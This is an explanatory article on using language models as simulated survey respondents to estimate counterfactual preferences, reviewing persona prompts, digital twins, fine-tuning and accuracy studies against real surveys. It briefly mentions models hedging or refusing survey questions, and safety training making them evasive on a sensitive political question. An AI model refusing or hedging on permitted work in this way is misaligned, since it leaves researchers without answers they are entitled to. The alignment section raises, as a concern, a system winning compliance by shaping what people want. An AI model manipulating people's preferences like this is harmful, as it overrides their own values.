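# Using language models as simulated survey respondents to estimate counterfactual preferences

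## Counterfactual preferences and how a language model is asked for them

A synthetic respondent is a language model prompted or trained to answer a survey as a given person, or a given kind of person, would. The practice spread quickly after 2022. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) describes an early study in which Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the demographic details of real participants in the American National Election Study and collected its answers. A silicon sample is a set of synthetic respondents that matches the make-up of a real population. Researchers use most silicon samples to estimate what people think now, but a model will also answer questions about hypothetical conditions, such as what these people would want if they had more options, better information or a different past. A counterfactual preference is what a person would prefer under conditions that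 differ from her actual ones, so a survey of people in their actual conditions cannot record it.

An invented example shows why someone might want to estimate counterfactual preferences. Ines is 34 and married, with three children under ten. The only employer that hires women from her town is a fruit-packing plant an hour away by bus. The plant is open four months a year, and the town has no nursery. When an interviewer asks Ines whether she would like a paid job, she says no.

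### What her "no" might mean

In *Sour grapes* (1982), Jon Elster used the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. He called such preferences adaptive, because people adjust what they want to what they can get. He was criticizing utilitarianism, which judges social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. On that view, the fox loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from him, even though he stopped wanting them only because he was sure he would never have them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, Elster had an unconscious process in mind. The fox stops wanting the grapes because it is uncomfortable to keep wanting them, which distinguishes adaptation from an ordinary change of mind after learning something.

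Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum worried about preferences that adapt more slowly. Sen wrote of people without enough food or shelter who score high on happiness because they have learned to want little. Nussbaum described Vasanti, an Indian woman whose husband beat her and who thought the beating bad but part of a woman's lot. Such people need not have given up a wish at any particular moment. Unlike the fox, who once wanted grapes, Ines may never have pictured herself in a job. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, concluded that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy, including some that many women hold about their own lives.

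Serene Khader turned the idea into a definition, which Ingrid Robeyns quotes in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*. A preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, if it formed under conditions that did not favour her flourishing, and if we do not think she would have formed it under better conditions. The last criterion is counterfactual, so someone could observe Ines for years without learning whether her preference meets it.

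None of this shows that Ines really wants a job. Khader lists mistakes that outsiders make, and each of them fits this case. Ines may want work but have sensibly decided that seasonal pay isn't worth two hours on a bus, in which case the obstacle is the town and not her psychology. She may be giving up income for time with her children. Or she may be living well in a way that a visitor fails to recognise. Donald Bruckner went further in *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009), arguing that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and that the person's own appraisal of the preference separates the good ones from the bad. The evidence on how common adaptation is also varies. Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt's work on a British cohort born in 1970, which found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who could stay in education chose to do so. She also cites David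 Clark, who found only limited support for the adaptation argument in development studies. Ines's circumstances are therefore a reason to ask why she said "no", but they don't establish the answer.

One approach is an option-set test, which checks whether Ines would still have the preference if she had had other options. The test has two versions that are easy to confuse. A researcher might imagine that a clinic and a workshop open in the town next month and start hiring women, or that Ines grew up in a town where women had always worked in such places. If her preference is a reluctant response to a bad bus service, the new jobs should be enough to change it. If it comes from lifelong habit, the new jobs may change nothing for years, and only a different upbringing would reveal the effect of having other options. Khader's definition is about how a preference formed, so it requires the upbringing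 version, which nobody can carry out on a living person.

An information test instead checks whether Ines would keep the preference if she were better informed. The idea has a long history in ethics. Loeb (1995) quotes Peter Railton's view that a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he had full information about his situation and made no errors of reasoning. Loeb also quotes Richard Brandt, who proposed calling a desire rational only if it would survive "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic."

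The two tests can disagree. Superson argues in *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests* (2005) that full information does not remove desires that oppression has deformed. Ines might know every relevant fact about the packing plant and still say no because those facts are discouraging. Robeyns points to the opposite problem, that a person may have an option and believe she does not. If the plant opened a crèche last spring and Ines never heard of it, someone using an option-set test would attribute her answer to a lack of options in the town, even though telling her about the crèche could fix the problem.

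This is why a value learner, an AI system that infers what people want and acts on the result, might want both stated and counterfactual preferences. In alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if success means satisfying expressed preferences, nothing distinguishes a system that respects people from one that wins their compliance by shaping what they want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences are evidence about a person's values and can stand in for them, but should not themselves be the target. If a system that allocates training places in Ines's region takes her "no" at face value, it offers her no place, few women train, no employer comes, and next year's survey finds the same "no". If it asks a language model what she would want in a better town, it may act on a stereotype of women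 like her and treat the result as her considered preference.

### Two answers, of which one is missing

Statisticians have a notation for this situation, potential outcomes, and Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, apply it to experiments on simulated people. Let A stand for the conditions: A = 0 for the town as it is, A = 1 for the altered town. Let Y be Ines's answer, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. She then has two potential outcomes. Y(0) is the answer she gives in actual conditions and Y(1) the answer she would give in the altered ones. The answer an interviewer records is

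Y = A·Y(1) + (1 − A)·Y(0).

For Ines, A is 0, so the interviewer records Y(0), which is "no", and leaves Y(1) blank. Waiting does not supply the missing answer. If the workshop opens next year and she says yes, she will be a year older with a child newly in school, and nobody will observe what she would have said that year in the unchanged town.

Someone might use a synthetic respondent to estimate any of several quantities, and the estimates can be good for one but bad for another.

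- *A group's answers in actual conditions.* This is the distribution of Y(0) among, say, married women in the region. An ordinary survey measures it.
- *The average change between conditions*, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E means the average over the population. Statisticians call this the average treatment effect. A randomised experiment can estimate it, because chance decides who gets which conditions and the people in the two arms are alike on average.
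- *One person's change*, Y(1) − Y(0) for Ines herself. No experiment of this kind measures it, since she can be in only one arm.

An invented example shows how far apart these can be. Out of 100 women like Ines, 20 say they want paid work, and 50 would say so in the altered town. The average change is 30 percentage points. That could mean that 30 women move from no to yes and nobody moves back. It could also mean that 50 women move from no to yes while all 20 who wanted work before no longer do, now that more money is coming into other households. Ines is one of the 80 who said no. Between 30 and 50 of those 80 would change their answer, so even if we knew both group totals exactly, we could only say that the chance she is one of them is between 37.5% and 62.5%.

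A model can be wrong about a group's present answers and right about how they would change, or the reverse. Suppose a model overstates women's wish for work by 15 points in both the actual town and the altered one. Its estimate of the group's present answers is wrong, but its estimate of the average change is exactly right. Another model could reproduce last year's labour survey exactly and still wrongly predict the effect of a workshop.

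### Building a synthetic respondent

The simplest method is a persona prompt, which tells the model whom to answer as. *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) divides its prompts into five parts: background on the survey and the task, the respondent's demographic profile, any further conditions that apply to the respondent, the type of prediction, and the format of the answer. The prompts are meant for cases such as a labour agency that has recorded its workers' age, education and job level but has never asked whether they are satisfied. The model predicts the missing answers.

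For Ines, a prompt for actual conditions might read:

> Answer a household survey as the following person. She is 34 and married, with three children under ten. She left school at 15. In her town the only employer that hires women is a fruit-packing plant an hour away by bus, open four months a year. There is no nursery. Question: Would you like to have a paid job? Reply with one word, yes or no.

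The counterfactual version changes the town and leaves the rest alone:

> Answer a household survey as the following person. She is 34 and married, with three children under ten. She left school at 15. In her town a clinic, a school kitchen and a clothing workshop hire women all year, within walking distance. There is a free nursery. Question: Would you like to have a paid job? Reply with one word, yes or no.

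An information test would keep the first town and add that she has read an accurate account of what the plant pays and how it treats its staff. The prompt for the upbringing version of the option-set test would say that she grew up in the second town, but then "left school at 15" may no longer be true. Whoever writes the prompt has to decide whether to keep that detail, and the decision is a guess about what is being studied.

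Prompts in real studies are often more insistent. The system prompt in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026), a study of simulated choice experiments, includes the instruction that "a valid response ALWAYS exists and MUST be generated", presumably because models otherwise refuse or hedge. Some researchers drop the role-play and ask the model to predict the person's answer as a political scientist would.

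Lin and colleagues note that a short persona prompt defines a distribution over people, not a single person. Thousands of women fit the demographic description of Ines, and the model could answer as any of them. Some researchers narrow the range by adding a life story: her mother sold cloth at the market until she married, her brother stayed on at school and she did not, and she kept the accounts for her uncle's shop one winter and liked it. Lin and colleagues report, from earlier work, that models given prompts of this length reproduce the spread of opinion in a population more accurately. The added length does not guarantee that the story is true of anyone, and if a researcher or a model invented it, the extra detail describes a more specific imaginary woman.

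A digital twin is built from one real person's earlier survey answers or an interview with that person. Zhao and colleagues describe the best-known example, in which Park and colleagues turned interviews into detailed memories for simulated individuals. Zhao and colleagues say this approach improves simulations but requires interviewing everyone first. A real person's characteristics alone are not enough to make a twin. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes 14,000 synthetic respondents, each built from the recorded attributes of one participant in the European Social Survey. It compares each synthetic respondent's answers to 15 attitude questions with the matching participant's own answers. The model seemed to apply a simple rule to a few cues, and the results did not support treating the simulated respondents as twins of individuals.

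The remaining method changes the model itself. In fine-tuning, engineers continue a model's training on survey data, so that its internal numbers, the weights, shift towards the answers people actually gave. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aplaud*, do this in two stages. They first train a single correction on everybody's answers. If W₀ is a matrix of the original weights, the corrected one is W₀ + UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold a small number of directions along which answers to the survey tend to vary and Σ holds the strength of each. Then they freeze U and V and learn for each person u a small matrix C_u that adjusts the strengths:

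W_u = W₀ + s·U(Σ + C_u)Vᵀ + a small personal remainder,

where s is a scaling factor. The idea is that people who answer the same questionnaire differ mostly along shared lines, so a person's 20 to 40 answers need only place her on those lines. In the configuration Li and colleagues describe, C_u has 4,096 entries per weight matrix and the remainder adds 8,192, while an earlier method that trained a separate module for each person needed 524,288. Training one person's version takes a minute or two on a single processor.

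Twins and fine-tuned models share a limitation in estimating counterfactual preferences. The interview with Ines and her past answers all come from the town as it is, so they are records of Y(0). They may describe her much better than a list of demographic facts does, which should help, but none of them shows how she would answer under A = 1. The model extrapolates its answers for the altered town from other people, or from what it learned in its original training about how such people talk.

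### Reading an answer off the model

Researchers can ask the model to pick one option, repeat the question many times or across many personas, and count the answers. Or they can ask it once for a distribution, such as the percentages of people with a given profile who would say yes and no.

Suppose a researcher runs the first prompt above 200 times and gets 24 yeses, then runs the second 200 times and gets 118. The estimated change is 94 out of 200, or 47 percentage points. If the researcher instead asks the same model for the distribution of answers, it might give 20% yes in the actual town and 55% in the altered one, a change of 35 points. Both figures estimate the average change among women who fit the description, so they apply to Ines only if she is typical of those women.

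The way a model is asked for a closed answer affects how well its answers match those of real respondents. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods, using ten open models, four surveys of political attitudes in the United States and Germany, and 32 million simulated answers. Forcing the model to choose one of the permitted options predicted individuals' answers best on three of the four surveys. Asking it to state a probability for every option best matched the spread of answers within subgroups overall. Reading the probabilities that the model assigns internally to the first word of its reply, as many earlier studies had done, gave poor results. Letting the model reason at length before answering brought no consistent improvement.

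The method of reading the model's answers also affected how stable they were. Ahnert and colleagues reversed the order of the options and replaced their full wording with letters. Neither change should affect the answers. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and among the larger models, forced choice scored 0.74 and first-word probabilities scored 0.27. A researcher trying to detect the effect of a new workshop needs a method whose answers don't shift by a similar amount when "no" is listed before "yes".

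Every method will get some people wrong. One of the hardest cases Ahnert and colleagues found in American election data was a strong Democrat from California who reported voting for Trump. No one could sensibly forecast that vote from those attributes. Ines may be a similar case. If so, a model that gives the most likely answer for women of her description will be wrong about her, even though its prediction is reasonable.

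### What makes the method attractive

Surveys are slow and expensive, and fewer people answer them than used to. Asking the same people a new question later is harder still because, as Li and colleagues note, participants drop out, tire of surveys and ask for larger payments. A researcher can get answers from a silicon sample the same day, and can ask a better question that afternoon. Li and colleagues list YouGov and Kantar among the firms that now sell synthetic survey answers, and quote a Qualtrics report that presents such answers as substitutes for human ones. Zhao and colleagues more cautiously offer their simulations as exploratory tools, not as a replacement for asking people.

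Price aside, language models are also attractive because researchers can ask them about conditions that no one can create for real people. Some counterfactual conditions can be created. A government could in principle open workshops in fifty randomly chosen towns and survey the women there two years later, though few governments will. Researchers can also inform real people and ask them again. Deliberative polls do this by surveying a representative group before and after it studies and discusses an issue, and *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) describes the argument for such polls as fundamentally counterfactual. But no one can give Ines another childhood. Philosophers who equate welfare with informed preferences have long met the objection that reconstructing those preferences is unfeasible. Fumagalli's *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories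 of Welfare* sets out to answer this objection and several others. A language model at least returns a definite reply when someone describes the other childhood and asks. For many such conditions there are no human answers to compare with the simulated ones, so researchers have to judge the method on questions that people have answered.

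## How closely synthetic respondents match real surveys

Researchers usually test synthetic respondents by asking them questions that real people have already answered. Argyle, Busby and colleagues ran the first extensive test of this kind in *Out of One, Many* (2022), using GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. They took participants in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 waves of the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of US voters, and turned each person's recorded details into a short first-person backstory. A typical backstory gives the speaker's ideology, party, race, sex, income and age, and stops where the answer to a survey question should come. GPT-3's completion of the text counted as that person's synthetic answer.

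Using real people's backstories solves a sampling problem. GPT-3 learned from internet text, and the people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of voters. If V is a vote and B a backstory, the share of people who vote a certain way is

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B),

where the sum runs over all backstories. The model's own mix of backstories, P(B), is skewed. Argyle and colleagues therefore took P(B) from a nationally representative survey and relied on GPT-3 only for P(V | B), the chance that someone with a given backstory votes that way. The correction is only as good as GPT-3's grasp of that second quantity.

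In one of three studies by Argyle and colleagues, GPT-3 listed four words to describe Democrats and four to describe Republicans, as people in an earlier survey had done. The researchers hired 2,873 people to judge the lists without knowing their source, and these judges took 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's for human work. In another study, GPT-3 predicted presidential votes from backstories that included party and ideology. Its predictions had a tetrachoric correlation of 0.9 or higher with the reported votes in all three elections. This measure treats each either-or choice as the result of an underlying leaning. The correlations are less impressive than they sound, because most Americans who name a party vote for its candidate. Argyle and colleagues wrote that matching a group's answers does not mean the model can simulate a specific individual.

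### Scoring a model against people's own consistency

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to simulate specific individuals. An AI interviewer talked with each of 1,052 US adults for about two hours about their life stories and their views on social issues. The participants then took the General Social Survey, a broad survey of American attitudes run since 1972, completed a personality questionnaire, and played several economic games for real money. To build each participant's digital twin, the researchers put the interview transcript in the prompt and told the model to answer as that person.

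People do not answer the same survey identically twice, so the researchers asked the participants to repeat it two weeks later. Suppose a woman answers 100 questions and gives the same answer to 80 of them the second time. If her digital twin matches 68 of her original answers, its raw accuracy is 68%, and its normalised accuracy is 68 divided by 80, or 0.85. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports that the interview-based twins scored about 0.85 in the first version of the study, while twins built from demographic facts alone scored about 0.70.

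A normalised score of 0.85 does not mean that a synthetic respondent is 85% of the way to a perfect copy. The current version of the study, which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also reports the accuracy of methods that use no information about the individual. The last two columns below are calculated from its figures for the General Social Survey.

| Method | Raw accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Share of the distance from "most common answer" to "own retest" |
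|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.44 | – |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Twin from demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Twin from interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Twin from interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| Participants' own retest | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

Predicting the most common answer to each question for every participant would score 0.75. Demographic facts added almost nothing to that score. The interviews closed half of the gap between 0.75 and participants' consistency with their own answers.

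The score can also exceed 1.00. If a woman gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time, two of her answers will agree 82% of the time (81% when both are usual, plus 1% when both are unusual). A model that always gave her usual answer would match her 90% of the time and score 1.10 (90% divided by 82%).

The interviews improved predictions of attitudes and personality but not of behavior in the economic games. The average error in the games was 0.27 for twins built from demographics and 0.29 for twins built from interviews and survey answers together, compared with 0.21 for the participants' own retest. A two-hour interview is evidently more useful for predicting a person's survey answers than their decisions about money.

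Another group's data gave similar scores. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes Twin-2K-500, a public dataset for building digital twins of more than 2,000 people from their answers to over 500 questions. The twins matched 72% of the answers that the researchers had held back, a normalised accuracy of 0.88. But the paper warns that the experiments and surveys behind such results may overlap with the models' training text.

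### Questions and years with no answers

Researchers can also test predictions by hiding more than a few of one person's answers. *AI-Augmented Surveys* (Kim and Lee, 2023) used General Social Survey responses from 68,846 people between 1972 and 2021, reduced to two options such as agree and disagree. Its system represents each question, respondent and survey year as a list of 50 numbers. A small language model, Alpaca-7B, represents the question's wording. The system learns the lists for people and years from the survey itself, so people with similar answers get similar lists. It then combines all three lists to predict whether a given person would agree with a given question in a given year.

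Kim and Lee hid scattered individual answers, then every answer to a question in a given year, then every answer to a question in all years. They measured how well the system predicted individual answers using AUC, the probability that it rates agreement as more likely for someone who agreed than for someone who disagreed. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. They also added up the individual predictions to estimate national percentages.

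| Task | Closest data the system could learn from | AUC | National percentages within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing answers | Other people's answers to the same question in the same year | 0.868 | 91.9% |
| Unasked years | Answers to the same question in other years | 0.862 | 73.6% |
| Unasked questions | Answers to other questions | 0.701 | 17.5% |

Filling in missing answers is useful to survey researchers, but doing it well is little evidence that a system can estimate counterfactual preferences, because other people have answered the same question under the same conditions. With unasked years and unasked questions, nobody in the data has given the answer that the system must predict, so those tasks come closer to asking about a town that doesn't exist. The system did well on unasked years. The General Social Survey has data on one question about same-sex marriage only from 2006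 onwards, and the system's estimates for earlier years closely followed 16 polls by other organisations between 1992 and 2015. In 1996 the survey stopped asking about busing children to integrate schools, and the system's estimate for 2019 was close to Gallup's result for a similar question that year.

Kim and Lee also ran this check on 624 cases in which another pollster had asked a question in a year when the General Social Survey had not. The estimates missed the other pollsters' figures by 12.0 points on average. When the General Social Survey and another pollster asked the same question in the same year, their results differed by almost as much, 11.2 points, so the comparison is too noisy to detect small errors. For questions asked in several other years, a trend line fitted to the past percentages did about as well as the language model. The model's advantage was on questions with only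 one other year of data, which is too little to fit a trend.

Predicting answers for a year when a question wasn't asked is still easier than predicting them for Ines's altered town, because nobody has answered any question from a town where the clinic and the workshop have opened. People surveyed in 1990 answered hundreds of other questions that reflect life and opinion at the time, and the system learned from those answers. This may be why scrambling the numbers for the survey year barely affected its predictions, lowering the AUC from 0.857 to 0.849, whereas scrambling the numbers for respondents lowered it to 0.720.

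Predicting answers to unasked questions is harder, even for a larger model. GPT-4o predicted 70.3% of individual answers correctly when given a person's demographic details and answers to the ten most closely related questions. Kim and Lee's system, built on a far smaller model, predicted 67.2% correctly.

Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, tested three language models on a telephone survey of 1,206 people in Taiwan, conducted after the 2024 elections. Each model received a respondent's demographic details and answers to 28 questions, then predicted that person's answers to 14 others. The best model, Qwen3.5, was right 52.1% of the time, compared with 46.6% for always choosing the most common answer. A random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees, reached 58.3%, but it had been trained on about 960 other respondents'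 answers to the same 14 questions.

The prompt helped the models by including the national distribution of answers to each target question, which nobody has for a real counterfactual. At least one of the 28 known answers was also on a related subject. Accuracy varied greatly by subject. The models averaged 67% on which party respondents thought would best improve welfare, an answer that closely follows party loyalty, and 23% on where respondents placed themselves between independence and unification with China. That question's eleven-point scale made exact matches harder, but the random forest still got 56%. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the models hedge on such a sensitive subject.

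Forecasting an event that happened after a model's training ended imitates a counterfactual better, because the model cannot have read how people reacted. Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans (2024), in *In Silico Sociology*, used a model trained on text published through 2019 and asked it about the COVID-19 pandemic as American liberals and conservatives. In 84% of cases, the simulated answers reproduced the partisan differences that pollsters later observed. Much of the gap between the two simulated groups came from differing appeals to freedom, safety and trust in institutions, which Americans had argued about long before the pandemic. So the model could apply a known disagreement to a new subject. Predicting which side will favour a measure more is easier than predicting how many people on each side will favour it, and estimating what women like Ines would want requires the second kind of prediction.

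### Pew's digital twins

In 2026 Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, gave three of its own surveys to digital twins of the respondents. The surveys took place in January, March and April, and the comparison used 6,700, 3,398 and 4,981 of their respondents, respectively. Each twin's profile contained the respondent's demographic details, voting history and 71 answers from a long political survey in 2025. The researchers also had GPT-5.1, in the role of a social scientist, write a short commentary on each profile to infer things the respondent had not stated directly. The twins then took the survey one question at a time, with their earlier answers added to the prompt. Twins of respondents who had answered in Spanish also answered in Spanish, and each twin saw the options in the same order as its respondent.

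In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) at Pew found an average error of 12 percentage points across nearly 300 questions. Two random samples of 5,000 people would typically differ by a point or so. Pew conducts surveys, so it has a stake in the outcome, but it gave its synthetic respondents much more information than a typical persona prompt contains. It also chose a demanding method, creating a separate record for every synthetic person so that the results could be broken down by party, race or age as in a real survey. The researchers acknowledge that asking a model directly for a group's percentages generally gives more accurate totals.

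The errors were not spread evenly. Smith and colleagues report that the twins did especially badly at representing Republicans and Black adults, and in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) they add that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups. The question of whether Americans approved of Donald Trump's performance as president shows how an error in one group affects the total:

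| Approve of Trump's performance | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All adults, real | 37% | 34% |
| All adults, synthetic | 46% | 46% |
| Republicans, real | 72% | 69% |
| Republicans, synthetic | 88% | 88% |
| Democrats, real | 6% | 5% |
| Democrats, synthetic | 7% | 8% |

These groups include independents who lean towards a party. The twins were nearly right about Democrats but missed the fall in support among Republicans. Real approval was last as high as the synthetic figure in February 2025, when Pew Research Center measured it at 47%. The twins' profiles came partly from answers given in 2025, and the models' training text ended before the survey. A digital twin of Ines would also go out of date if her town changed.

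Questions about recent events had similar errors. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, the twins put Republican approval of the US strikes at 93%, when the real figure was 67%. They matched Democratic approval exactly, at 9%, but estimated that 94% of Democrats thought the war would leave the Iranian people worse off, when the real figure was 56%. More than 120 of the questions had appeared in earlier Pew surveys, and the average error on these was also 12 points, regardless of how much opinion had changed over the years.

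The synthetic respondents' answers were also much less varied. On 47% of the questions, at least one answer option drew no synthetic respondents, which happened on none of the questions in the human surveys. Pew Research Center found this lack of variety in answers about daily life as well as politics. No synthetic respondent reported sleeping four hours or less a night, while 5% of real adults did. When asked whether China or the United States benefits more from trade between them, 98% of synthetic respondents said China, compared with 42% of real adults.

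Uniform answers from synthetic respondents are a particular problem for counterfactual questions. If every synthetic respondent already gives the same answer, no change in conditions can make that answer more common. If none of them chooses an option with or without a new workshop, the workshop's estimated effect on that choice will be zero, even if the real effect is large.

### The choice of model

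For the January survey, Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) compares two models' simulations of the same 6,700 people. The average error was 11.4 points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 13.3 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.1. These averages are close, but the models were accurate on almost entirely different questions.

| Share of adults | Real | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
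|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied with the way things are going in the country | 69% | 70% | 100% |
| Believe most big issues have clear solutions | 56% | 25% | 57% |
| Want abortion legal in all cases | 23% | 13% | 16% |
| Want abortion illegal in all cases | 11% | 0% | 4% |

GPT-5.1 tended to choose the ends of a scale, such as "extremely" or "not at all", and Opus 4.6 tended to choose the middle. Among real Republican respondents, 74% viewed Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, favourably. Among simulated Republicans, 85% of Opus 4.6's viewed him favourably, while 63% of GPT-5.1's viewed him *unfavourably*. A researcher without a human survey could not have known which result was closer to real opinion. Anthropic has since released newer models, and Pew acknowledges that these and better ways of building synthetic samples could reduce the errors.

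Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* compares answers from a system called THESEUS with those of real people. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it competes with synthetic polling. THESEUS's estimate of Trump's approval was within 2.1 points of a real poll, and its estimate of which party people would vote for in Congress was within 1.8 points. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. Raising the number of digital twins from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, as one would expect if most of the error comes from the model, since a larger sample reduces only chance variation.

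The average error within each party was above 10 points because these twins pulled every group towards an even split, whereas Pew's twins pushed the parties too far apart. Since the errors ran in opposite directions, no single rule, such as moving groups closer together, can correct simulated groups in every study.

Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares synthetic data and human polls with the actual votes in 14 Senate races in the November 2026 midterms. It measures how far each method missed the margin between the two main parties, using root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large misses. The error was 8.3 points for the synthetic data and 6.4 points for averages of human polls from the same day. With only 14 races, that gap could easily be partly due to luck. Elections are also a favourable subject for synthetic polls,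 because candidates and parties are among the things people write about most.

### Simpler methods as a yardstick

Whether a model does well by predicting 58% of people's answers depends on how predictable those answers are. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared four models with what they call a demographic lookup. To predict the answer of a 40-year-old Republican woman with a degree who lives in the South, the lookup finds real people with the same details and returns their most common answer. If there are too few such people, it ignores some of the details. Chen and colleagues built the lookup from half of the respondents in each survey and tested it on the other half.

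On ten questions from the General Social Survey, the lookup was right 58.9% of the time, and the best language models tied with it. A logistic regression, a standard statistical model given the same demographic details, reached 62.2%. The language models fell well behind the lookup on 16 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in 63 countries about subjects such as religion, immigration and corruption. The lookup was right 38.8% of the time, compared with 17.0% to 24.9% for the language models when they had to give a single answer. Many of these questions use long scales, where a near miss counts as wrong. Even with credit for near misses, the best language model was off by 1.83 scale points on average, compared with 1.74 for the lookup.

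The same models did well on whole groups. When Chen and colleagues asked for a probability for each option instead of one answer, the distributions for the US questions nearly matched the real ones. This fits what Ahnert and colleagues found about stated probabilities, and it explains how studies of the same technique can reach such different conclusions. A model may estimate roughly what share of Americans trust their banks, yet its answer about whether a particular American does may add nothing to what demographics already predict. The models also tended to greatly overestimate how well demographic details predict opinion, an error that matters most for people who differ from the majority of their group.

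In the models' defence, Chen and colleagues gave them only demographic details, and Park and colleagues' results show that interviews and survey answers contain much more information. With that richer material, Park and colleagues' twins predicted 72.8% of answers without having seen other participants' answers to the same questions. A statistical model trained on those answers predicted about the same share (72.6%).

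The other defence is that the lookup needs real people who have answered the same question in the same conditions. It would work well for a question about next year's bus fares, once a few hundred people had answered. For Ines's altered town there are no answers to look up, but a language model will still reply. The lookup is therefore a test of whether role-playing a person adds any information about her, rather than a rival method for estimating counterfactual preferences. With demographic prompts, role-playing mostly hasn't added any.

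### Whether the people match as well as the percentages

A synthetic sample can match the percentages for every question in a survey and still misrepresent how each person's answers go together. Suppose a survey asks 100 women whether they want a paid job and whether they would use a nursery. Fifty say yes to both and fifty say no to both. In the synthetic sample, fifty want a job but would not use a nursery, and fifty would use a nursery but do not want a job. Each question has 50% yes in both samples, so comparing them one question at a time reveals no error. But no synthetic woman gives the same pair of answers as any real one, and a planner who relied on the synthetic sample would wrongly conclude that women who want a paid job would not use a nursery.

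Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, propose a measure that detects this, which they call the respondent coverage gap. They treat each person's answers to 100 questions as a single point, and the distance between two people is the average difference between their answers. For each real person they find the nearest synthetic one. They then take the distance that 95% of real people fall within, so that the result reflects poorly matched people without depending on a few oddities. Finally they divide by the same figure for real people and their nearest real neighbours:

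coverage gap = (95th percentile of distances from real people to the nearest synthetic person) ÷ (95th percentile of distances from real people to the nearest other real person).

A value of 1 means the synthetic sample covers the population as well as another sample of real people would. When Kumagae and Kaneko replaced the synthetic sample with a second human sample, they got 1.001 and 1.000 on their two surveys, so the measure works as intended.

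All six models tested left some real people without a close match. The gap ranged from 1.199 to 1.275 for US respondents to the World Values Survey and from 1.277 to 1.370 for the American National Election Studies. The researchers also generated artificial respondents by drawing each answer independently from the real percentages. This produced gaps of 1.158 and 1.250, smaller than any model's on the same survey. A Gaussian copula, a statistical method that also reproduces how pairs of answers go together, produced gaps of 1.041 and 1.091.

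The comparison favors the statistical methods because they were fitted to the same real people they had to match. Kumagae and Kaneko therefore present them as a reference for what is possible with human data, and checked whether the models could match them under better conditions. Adjusting the simulated answers so that each question had the right percentages made the models score better than the jumbled people but not the copula. Showing some models all of a synthetic person's earlier answers, instead of at most three, had the same effect. Generating more people improved the scores slowly. With 10,000 synthetic people for every 100 real ones, three models that the researchers could run themselves still scored between 1.09 and 1.13.

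Some models produced only people close to typical profiles, and others produced combinations of answers that real people seldom give. These faults need not distort an estimate of how many women in a region want paid work, because that estimate uses one answer from each person. They do matter for predicting which women would change their minds. For example, to learn whether a nursery would change the answers of women who already want to work, a planner needs synthetic women who combine answers about work, children and money the way real women do.

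### From observed conditions to unobserved ones

Suppose two models both estimate that 20% of women like Ines want paid work, the correct figure in the earlier example. One uses a rule of thumb that married women with several young children and little schooling mostly say no. The other accounts for how a nursery, a long bus ride or a seasonal contract affects such women's answers. Both models score the same against a survey of the actual town. In the altered town, the first would still estimate 20%, while the second might estimate 50%, the correct figure for that town in the example.

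Simulated respondents that match real surveys poorly can still be useful for estimating a change, because an error that is the same in both towns does not affect the estimate. But someone has to check that the error stays the same when conditions change. Pew's twins overstated Trump's approval by 9 points in January and by 12 points in April, because real approval fell while the simulated figure stayed at 46%.

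A match with real surveys can show that a model has learned how opinions go together and who tends to hold them, which it needs for most counterfactual questions. The match is stronger evidence when the model had less to copy from. Reproducing a well-known approval rating is weak evidence, and predicting reactions to a pandemic from text written before it is considerably stronger. For Ines, a researcher could look for real towns with a clinic and a workshop and check whether the model matches the women there too. A model that relied only on family size and schooling would fail that test if women with the same details gave different answers in the two kinds of town. But employers choose where to open, and women who want work may move to where the jobs are, so the towns would differ in more than their employers. A model could therefore match surveys from both kinds of town and still be wrong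 about what a new workshop would change for the women who already live in Ines's town.

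## Errors for minority groups

A model can estimate a national percentage almost correctly and still be far off for a small group. If the group makes up 5% of the population and the model's estimate for it is off by 20 points, that error shifts the national figure by only one point. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* describes tests in which language models came within about 4 points of Donald Trump's real approval rating overall but missed by more than 10 points on average within subgroups.

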